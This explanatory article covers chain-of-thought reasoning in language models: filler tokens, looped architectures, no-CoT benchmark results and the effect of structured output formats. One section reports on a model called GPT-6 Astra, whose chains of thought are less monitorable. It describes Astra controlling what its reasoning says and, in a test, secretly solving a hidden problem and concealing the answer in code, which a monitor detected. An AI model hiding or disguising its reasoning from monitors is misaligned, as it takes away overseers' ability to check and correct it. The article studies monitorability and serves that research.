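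A reward for correct answers does not specify what a model should compute at an empty position. If the model can earn the same reward by getting better at answering directly, training does little to favor a more complicated method. The successful methods provide more guidance. Pfau and colleagues trained their small transformer on written lists of the sums it could compute in parallel, and the mask in Abstract Chain-of-Thought forces useful information through the abstract positions. Pretraining with pauses provides far more training on them than fine-tuning can.

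It may still be possible to teach models to use filler. These failures involve one model and mostly short calculations, and some Claude and Gemini models do benefit from filler. Abstract Chain-of-Thought does not show whether it is possible, because its tokens vary with the problem and so are not empty.

### Running the same layers several times

Recurrent depth, or looping, adds serial steps without adding tokens. The network runs some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. Its vectors pass through 22 layers, then through the same 22 again, so the longest chain of steps in one forward pass grows from 22 to 44.

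Looping mainly saves memory for weights. Nanbeige stores the weights of 22 layers, but it needs about as much computation as a model with 44. It also needs as large a KV cache, because each layer receives different vectors on the second pass and so computes different keys and values. The developers found that sharing one cache between the passes made the model worse, and that a third pass improved it too little to be worth adding.

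*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model that repeats a group of layers as many times as the user chooses. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two initial layers, a group of four layers that it repeats, and two final layers. Before each repetition, it combines the group's previous output with the output of the initial layers, so it keeps direct access to the input.

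The number of loops varied at random during training to prepare the model for different amounts of computation. With 8 loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 layers, and with 64 loops it has 260. It can stop looping early for a token once another loop hardly changes its predictions. Performance on HellaSwag, the test of everyday continuations, levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, continued to improve.

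This pattern suggests that looping helps mainly with multi-step problems. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka also discusses, tested memory and reasoning separately. Looping barely changed how much a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, which can add far more depth than extra loops. Going from 8 loops to 64 makes each pass about seven times as deep, while writing 1,000 tokens can make the longest chain of steps about 1,000 times as long. But a model that can do more steps in its loops may need to write fewer of them down, and the vectors that pass from one loop to the next are unreadable.

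Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, an article in *Fortune*, reports that studies have found looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and KV cache. The looped models needed about 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. These figures are the better guide to the effect of looping itself, because the models were matched on those three measures.

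### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. According to Kahn, OpenAI used looping in only part of the network, and several of its researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

A looped reasoning model writes a readable chain of thought before its final answer, and it runs its loops before every token of both. The claim in Kahn's article that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore not true of looped reasoning models.

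OpenAI's public statements are less specific. Responding to this report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's but did not mention looping. Raschka points out that adding ordinary layers could also produce that depth. He considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but noted in September that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chains of thought are shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and are more often empty or nearly empty. This accounts for most of the decline in how much a monitor can learn from them. OpenAI says Astra writes less because it seems both less inclined to put its reasoning into words and less in need of doing so.

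In the system card, OpenAI rules out an architectural cause only for a related change, which is that Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as alternating between upper and lower case. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain this greater control, and has found that this control rises with the ability to answer without a chain of thought.

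OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote in a social media post, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that OpenAI believes the overall decline in monitorability comes from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or training that directly targeted the chain of thought.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons, none of them architectural, why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming harder to rely on. Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and communication, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

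More capable models often have shorter reasoning, whether or not they use loops. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance. A better model may make fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability doesn't explain the whole decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. It proposes other possible causes, including looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and pretraining data that describes how AI companies monitor their models. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in whether they loop.

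Pachocki's figure limits what looping could explain. Even if Astra's passes are twice as deep as GPT-4's, one pass cannot replace thousands of written tokens that each depend on the last. The extra depth could, however, be enough to solve short problems that almost fit into a single pass, and an empty chain of thought is most plausible on those problems.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide longer reasoning. While working on a programming task, the model had to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the secret work. Astra therefore still needed detectable working to solve problems of this length.

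Future models could depend less on such working. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra to use many loops and currently runs it with only a few. If so, the company could increase the number with little effort. Geiping and colleagues have shown that this is technically possible with a model that can run 8 or 64 loops using the same weights. Pachocki's statement about depth covers OpenAI's present models but leaves open how many loops, if any, they used in training.

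## How much written reasoning helps current models

In 2024, prompting a model for a chain of thought greatly improved its answers to mathematics and logic problems but helped little with other questions. Since then, many models have begun to write out steps unprompted, so asking for them now adds little. The strongest models can also solve many of the same problems in a single forward pass. Written reasoning can still help most on problems with many exact steps that depend on one another, such as sudoku, where GPT-6 Astra gets only 31% right if it answers immediately.

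### Mathematics and logic in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between prompts for a chain of thought and prompts for a direct answer. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without a chain of thought and 56.8% with one.

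They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 41.6 points on MATH, a harder set. Questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. One of these asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, which a model can answer by associating the description with a waterfall, without calculating anything.

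On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. The sign predicts the benefit well because it usually indicates that the question requires calculation.

Several apparent exceptions also involve calculation or logic. A spatial task in BIG-Bench Hard depends on counting the steps someone takes. One section of MMLU requires the model to make moral judgements about two situations and combine them into one answer. But tasks with several steps don't always benefit. Written reasoning brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions each link several facts, perhaps because a model can often link two or three facts in one pass.

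Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which benefits from a chain of thought. In the weekday problem, planning means recognising that the answer depends on the remainder of 100 divided by 7, and execution means working it out. Models executed a plan more accurately with a chain of thought than when they answered directly. They did better still when they wrote the plan in a formal language and a separate program solved it. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying results from one step to the next, which ordinary software does more reliably.

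### Asking for steps and training a model to write them

A prompt such as "think step by step" can lose its effect once a model writes out its steps without being asked, even if the steps remain just as useful. Suppose a model gets 60% of some problems right when it answers at once and 90% when it writes out its steps. If it writes steps in 95% of its replies without the prompt, it scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5%. Prompting it to write steps every time then adds only 1.5 points, although writing steps adds 30 points over answering at once.

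The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking models of the time to think step by step improved their answers to difficult science questions. The request slightly raised the average accuracy of ordinary models, but it also made their answers more variable and caused errors on some questions they otherwise got right. It had little effect on models that already wrote steps by default. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from it and took 20% to 80% longer to reply.

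Training a model to reason changes it much more than prompting it to reason does, because training affects how the network uses the text as well as whether it writes any. In Greenblatt's test, reasoning doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems. The shrinking benefit of prompting is therefore not evidence that reasoning models would do as well without their chains of thought.

Researchers can also make a reasoning model skip its usual reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma and colleagues prefilled the reasoning section with a statement that the model had finished thinking. With a limit of 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of problems from a 2023 mathematics competition this way, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned as usual.

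However, the replies still contained worked solutions, so this experiment compares short written reasoning with long written reasoning. Under a tight limit, a long chain of thought may also run out of tokens before it reaches a result. An explicit thinking phase can therefore be a poor use of 700 tokens, but writing some reasoning could still help a lot.

### Matching the amount of computation

A model that writes 2,000 tokens uses far more computation than one that writes a single number. Sprague and colleagues therefore did not count the 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic as a success for chains of thought. They argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining answers to several different prompts.

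Suppose a direct answer is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. If the model answers 20 times and a program picks the most common answer, that answer will usually be right. Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. It also adds only parallel computation, because no answer can build on another. It therefore can't replace a chain of thought on a problem that needs more serial steps than a forward pass allows.

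Ma and colleagues used a related method, generating several of their shortened replies at the same time and combining them, with a program to check the solutions where one was available. The results were comparable to ordinary reasoning that took up to nine times as long. "Equal compute" can thus mean an equal number of tokens or an equal waiting time, and a method that does better on one measure may do worse on the other.

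### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

As a chain of thought gets longer, accuracy often rises up to a point and then falls. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as an inverted U. It also cites work in which reasoning models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for a marginal improvement.

One explanation is that each step is another chance to make a mistake. The table shows an invented example in which two models can divide the same problem into 5, 20 or 100 steps. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to be right.

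| Number of steps | Weaker model: each step right | Weaker model: all right | Stronger model: each step right | Stronger model: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 98% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 99.5% | 61% |

Wu and colleagues found that models' accuracy rose and then fell as their reasoning got longer, according to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). The best length was shorter for more capable models. For example, a weaker model might do best with 20 steps and a stronger one with 5. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that the errors come from limits on attention, not from the difficulty of the individual steps. Whichever is the cause, a reasoning model that writes less than its predecessor may be closer to its best length.

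Unlike in the example, models can check their work, so a longer text can correct errors as well as add them. A model can also switch between approaches too quickly to finish any of them. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites measurements in which wrong responses contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than correct ones. These figures don't prove that the extra text caused the errors, because hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers.

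Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test, since it changes the text without changing the problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports this experiment on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or intend. Long reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced these failures. A moderate amount of reasoning worked best.

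The models in that study also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options. The order of the steps mattered here, and more text would not have helped if it only defended an option.

On some tasks, even a short chain of thought can make models less accurate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people less accurate. Chains of thought clearly lowered models' accuracy on three of them. The largest difference was 36.3 points, between the reasoning model o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly, though the two models may differ in other ways.

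One of the three tasks was to learn an artificial grammar. The model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judges whether new strings follow them too. As *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people do better at such tasks when they rely on an implicit sense of the pattern than when they reason about it explicitly. A model may likewise pick up many weak regularities in parallel. If it writes down one simple rule and applies it, it may ignore the rest.

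Extended thinking still has mixed effects in more recent models. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that it helped on questions about what a speaker means, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on some that depend on what a phrase applies to. On these questions, the model sometimes reached the correct answer first and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

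Reasoning can also interfere with the use of tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model did worse with thinking than without:

- It worked out a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, whereas without thinking it ran code and got it right.
- It formed a guess about part of the question and searched for confirmation of the guess, whereas a neutral search found the answer at once.
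- It concluded that an online document was out of reach and never tried to open it.

These are selected examples, so they illustrate how reasoning can go wrong without indicating how often it does.

### GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought

Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra can answer many questions that earlier models could not. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 sets of problems. The table compares some of its scores with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, both without a chain of thought. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column, which gives the most that written reasoning could add to Astra's score, in percentage points.

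| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 | 0 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 | 0 |
| What story characters believe | 59 | 99 | 1 |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 | 3 |
| Visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 | 8 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 | 11 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 23 |
| Harder visual patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 | 45 |
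| Logic puzzles (Puzzle Baron) | 3 | 35 | 65 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 69 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 76 |
| Hash functions | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 | 85 |

Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with an average gain of 19.5 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models received different system prompts, and because GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times and Astra once.

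The post gives no scores with a chain of thought, so the last column shows the most that a chain of thought could add. In 2024, written steps could raise a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by as much as 66.9 points. On similar problems in GSM1k, they can raise Astra's score by at most 3 points.

Astra's score on competition mathematics can be roughly compared with Greenblatt's results for Opus 4.5, since the name and size of the set suggest that most of the problems are the same. Astra scored 77% without any written steps, while Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered immediately and 90.6% with reasoning. A newer model can thus do in its activations much of what a model from late 2025 had to write out.

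OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Neither benchmark is among the 37 sets, so these scores don't show how much Astra gains from reasoning on the tasks in the table.

Scores on six of the sets are also harder to interpret because those sets ask for longer output. On Codeforces, one of the six, Astra solved 79% of programming problems without writing any reasoning first. But each line of its program became input for the next, so the 79% doesn't measure what Astra can do in a single forward pass.

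### Minutes of human work

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also expresses Astra's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The post estimates this by fitting a falling curve to the model's success rate on problems of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

Astra did so well on ten of the sets that the curve hardly fell. On the 31 sets with short answers, the best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The post therefore adds ten imaginary sets of problems that take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

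Assuming zero is reasonable for problems that take days, but the number of imaginary sets is arbitrary and affects the result. If the shortest imaginary problems take two hours, adding one set gives a horizon of about 1.1 hours and adding 20 gives 16 minutes. The post gives 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

For GPT-5.5, the corresponding figure was 3 minutes, with a range of less than one minute to about an hour. The study that created the test suite, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes, and may have reached 30, in September 2026.

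The average hides large differences between tasks. The estimated horizon is 15 to 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 1.5 to 3 minutes for sudoku, and 15 to 32 seconds for KenKen. A person may spend most of the time on a competition problem looking for an approach, which a model trained on a wide range of text may recognise at once. Human time is therefore a poor guide to the number of serial steps a problem requires.

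### What the puzzles have in common

Sudoku and KenKen require a long series of exact deductions. A sudoku with 30 given digits has 51 empty cells, and each digit filled in removes possibilities from other cells. A transformer can examine many cells in parallel, but it needs a new round of computation whenever one deduction depends on another, and all the rounds have to fit into its layers. If logic alone isn't enough, a person tries a digit and erases it if it leads to a contradiction. A model that answers at once has to consider such alternatives in parallel.

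KenKen adds arithmetic to the task of filling a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column. The numbers in each marked group of cells must also give a stated result. In a 6 × 6 grid, three cells that multiply to 24 could hold 1, 4 and 6; 2, 3 and 4; or 2, 2 and 6. The model has to keep all three possibilities open until other groups rule some out.

Astra nevertheless followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error, so it can evidently handle ten dependent steps if each is simple and leaves only one item to carry forward. The puzzles involve many rounds and many values that the model has to remember at once. Writing out the solution removes both difficulties, because each round starts again at the bottom layer and every value is stored in the text.

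A low score can have causes other than too few serial steps. Crosswords depend heavily on recall and on the letters inside words, which tokens partly hide from the model. The 24% score on crosswords could reflect weak recall and limited access to spelling as much as too few steps.

The number of steps in a problem can also be misleading, because a model may do them in parallel. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o on chains of small sums. The chain x = 5 + 3, y = x − 2, z = y + 4 has three steps, but a model can skip them by adding 5, 3 and 4 and subtracting 2, in any order, to get 10.

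The shortcut fails if the second step is y = 12 − x. Subtracting *x* reverses the signs of the 5 and the 3, so the model can't determine those signs until it has taken this step into account. As the share of such steps rose, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. It was more accurate on nine-step problems with no such steps than on three-step problems with two.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) looked for intermediate results in the activations. In an ordinary model told to answer immediately, the first and last results were readable, but there was little sign that the model had worked through the steps between them. A model trained to reason without text did compute the steps in order, from lower to higher layers. The second result began to emerge at layer 20 in a three-step problem and at layer 23 in a four-step problem. Longer problems therefore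 needed later layers, and a long enough problem would eventually need more layers than the model has.

Astra's perfect score on look-ups and its 15% on KenKen are consistent with the limited-layers explanation. Outsiders can't tell from these scores which method Astra uses, because they can't inspect its activations.

### Hidden reasoning and memorised answers

A score meant to show how a model performs without chain-of-thought is not a good measure of that if the model reasons anyway. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that some reasoning models keep reasoning when told to answer directly, and may even discard a correct answer they were given and reason again. Experimenters therefore can't rely on the prompt alone and have to check for reasoning tokens and for working in the reply.

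Astra's interface reported no reasoning tokens. That count comes from OpenAI, but the scores provide some independent support for it. If Astra had done lengthy hidden reasoning before each answer, it would probably have solved far more than 15% of the KenKen puzzles, most of which take a person a few minutes at most.

Memorised answers are harder to rule out. GPQA Diamond and many competition problems have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on their solutions. Memorisation raises scores more when the model answers without written reasoning, because a model that can work out the answer in writing doesn't need a memorised one. The measured benefit of written reasoning then shrinks even if the model has become no better at solving new problems.

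Testing a model on problems it can't have seen avoids the risk that it has memorised the answers. GSM1k consists of new problems written in the style of GSM8K to detect memorisation, which makes Astra's 97% more convincing, as long as the problems have stayed out of its training data. A computer can also generate new look-up chains or arithmetic for every test. Astra's gain of 37 points over GPT-5.5 on look-ups is therefore hard to attribute to memorisation, but its gain of 25 points on GPQA Diamond could be partly due to it.

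### Better prediction and less need for text

As models get better at predicting text, they also get better at answering immediately. Developers measure prediction with perplexity. If a text has *n* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, the log-perplexity is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the log-perplexity is about 1.07. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.9, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time.

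*Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A likely reason lower perplexity helps is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. If a document gives the result right after "1234 × 5678 =", a model can predict the digits well only if it can calculate them without writing anything first. Training on prediction therefore rewards the kind of computation that tests without a chain of thought measure.

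draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, likewise reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. A correlation across released models can't isolate the cause, because newer models also differ in size, architecture and later training. Astra is an example. It made a large jump in no-CoT ability, but it also reportedly loops part of its network, as Kahn (2026) describes.

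OpenAI notes that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity but drastically increases what the model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, though they are almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

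The similarity may be partly an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because log-perplexity is measured per token. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a model can improve without its log-perplexity falling. But perplexity has clearly fallen since GPT-5.3, and Astra's higher no-CoT scores date from this later period.

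## Output order, prefaces and structured formats

Users and developers affect what a model writes before its answer whenever they ask for an explanation, an outline or a particular format. An ordinary language model can't revise text it has already written, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't change it. The request for an explanation could still affect the answer, because the model reads the request first. But in a 2022 test, when LaMDA followed examples that put the reasoning after the answer, its answers improved little or not at all.

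### Answer first or reasoning first

Developers often ask for replies in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field, so that a program can find it. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and works 45 hours. A correct reply could take either of these forms:

```
{"reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400. 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460.", "answer": 460}
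{"answer": 460, "reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400. 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460."}
```

In the first reply, the total is already in the text when the model reaches the "answer" field, so it only has to copy the number. In the second, it has to work out the overtime hours, the overtime rate and both amounts before it has written any of them. If it mistakenly applies the overtime rate to all 45 hours, it writes 540. The model may get 460 in the reasoning that follows, but a program that reads only the "answer" field still receives 540.

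Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested both orders with GPT-4o on reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. Over three runs, accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found a much larger difference with Qwen2.5-7B. Each of their 1,000 problems requires the model to find several numbers in a long passage and put them into a formula such as (*X* + *Y*) × *Z*. The model solved 91.8% of them with the reasoning first and 29.4% with the answer first.

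Order matters less when the reasoning has no intermediate results to pass on. In a test from the blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, four GPT models named the style of a painting, and changing the order moved their accuracy by less than two points in either direction. In a harder version, the models also had to pick a string whose length depended on the style. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with the reasoning first, while the other three again changed by less than two points. These scores are too low to show much about the harder task.

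The best explanation for this pattern is that the model uses intermediate results it has already written, since the large gains come from problems with intermediate values. But putting the reasoning first also adds token positions before the answer, and these tests don't separate the two effects.

Developers can get the wrong order without noticing. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's JSON mode on one reasoning task in 2024, it put the answer before the reasoning in every reply. According to *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Google's Gemini interface once sorted the fields alphabetically, so "answer" came before "reasoning" whatever order the developer had specified.

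Diffusion language models are a partial exception to the left-to-right rule because they fill in a whole block of text over many rounds. When the answer had to come first, LLaDA, one such model, saw its score on the problems of Yu and colleagues fall only from 69.0% to 57.3%. LLaDA usually fixes its highest-confidence tokens first. On average, it settled the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of 256 rounds, and the answer to the most complicated formula after about 203. It could therefore write much of the reasoning before the answer, even though the answer appeared earlier in the text.

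The order in which LLaDA fixes its tokens only partly explains why its accuracy drops less than Qwen's. When Yu and colleagues made it work from left to right, its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%, still a much smaller drop than Qwen's. LLaDA's answer position can attend to the blank positions after it, which may let the model do more computation.

### The dispute over JSON

A required format might make a model reason less well, even when the reasoning comes first. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it often does. The table gives their results on GSM8K's word problems, in per cent, averaged over several wordings of the prompt. In the last column, the prompt also specified the fields.

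| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON with set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Some of these losses may come from broken formatting. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of Claude's JSON replies on this test and 23% of Llama's. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing errors but still lost 25 points when the prompt specified the fields.

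On classification tasks, models often did at least as well with the strictest format as with free text. Gemini, for example, was considerably better at choosing among 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped by ruling out invalid answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply on behalf of .txt, which develops structured-output software, Kurt pointed out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields, while the free-text prompt described the expected reply in detail. How answers were extracted also mattered. In a set of recorded free-text replies from Llama 3 8B, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35%, a second language model in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns in 61%.

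Kurt then reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% on GSM8K, compared with 77% for unstructured output. It also scored higher on joining the last letters of four names (77% to 73%) and on tracking shuffled objects (44% to 41%). The letter test has only 150 questions, so the four-point difference is six answers.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), another post by Castillo, reproduced Kurt's results for Llama but found a different pattern with GPT-4o-mini. That model scored about the same in each format on GSM8K and the letter task, but on shuffled objects it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% in JSON that the software forced to fit a schema (a specification of the fields). With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Bad prompts therefore explain much of the original result, but Castillo couldn't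 close the gap on shuffled objects by improving them.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that output format had almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, using matched prompts that asked for reasoning and an answer in every format. They judged each of the 24 combinations of task and format at two levels of significance, and report no causal effect in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. At the stricter level, only two combinations showed an effect, which is not much more than chance would produce. JSON slightly lowered accuracy on shuffled objects, and YAML slightly raised it on last letters.

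### Format instructions and constrained decoding

A format can affect a model through instructions in the prompt, and the software may also enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that blocking tokens in the answer can't lower accuracy if the reasoning before it stays the same and the format allows the correct answer.

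The proof follows from how the software redistributes probability. If *P* is the probability of the correct answer without the constraint, its probability with the constraint is *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ). Each *Z* is the share of probability the model gave to allowed tokens at that step, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the correct answer is one token with probability 0.6, a wrong but valid answer has 0.2, and invalid tokens have the remaining 0.2. Blocking the invalid tokens raises the correct answer to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the wrong one to 0.25.

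Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the last-letter task with six Qwen models, using the same reasoning text with and without a requirement that the answer be exactly four letters. The requirement raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Because the reasoning was identical, the gain came from fewer invalid answers.

However, the proof does not cover a format that changes the reasoning itself. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this on ten models with competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Averaged over six open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Asking for the format accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 percentage points lost.

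Lee and colleagues found that enforcing the format caused a small further loss, while Nguyen and colleagues found gains. One reason may be that Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted those replies as wrong, which left more room for enforcement to improve scores. Lee and colleagues also enforced the format in the field that contained the reasoning.

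GPT-5.4-nano solved 88.9% of the mathematics problems in free text and nearly as many when the prompt asked for XML, but its accuracy fell by 59 points when the software enforced the XML. The model often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, handled the same format well, so the failure seems specific to one model.

Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a large loss for the same Haiku model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs. The detailed prose prompt asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, but not in JSON.

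| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Differences between the schemas help explain the conflicting results for Haiku. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than reasoning and an answer, while Fan's prompt was 1,774 characters long and also asked for the known values, an approach and a check of the steps. With Fan's prompt, Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit, so the limit can't explain its loss.

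Fan attributes such losses to reasoning and formatting competing for a model's limited capacity. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes a similar argument about small models, which may need to write down partial results but have to fit them into fields designed for software. The output can then be valid JSON with a wrong answer. Stronger models may face the same problem on harder tasks. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 128 of 133 problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 121 in JSON.

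The most restrictive interface Fan tested was a forced tool call, in which the model must reply by filling in the inputs of a program. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% this way, compared with 60% in free text. It wrote no reasoning before the call, so the loss is much like the one caused by putting the answer first. When the model could choose whether to use the tool, it mostly didn't, and scored 57%.

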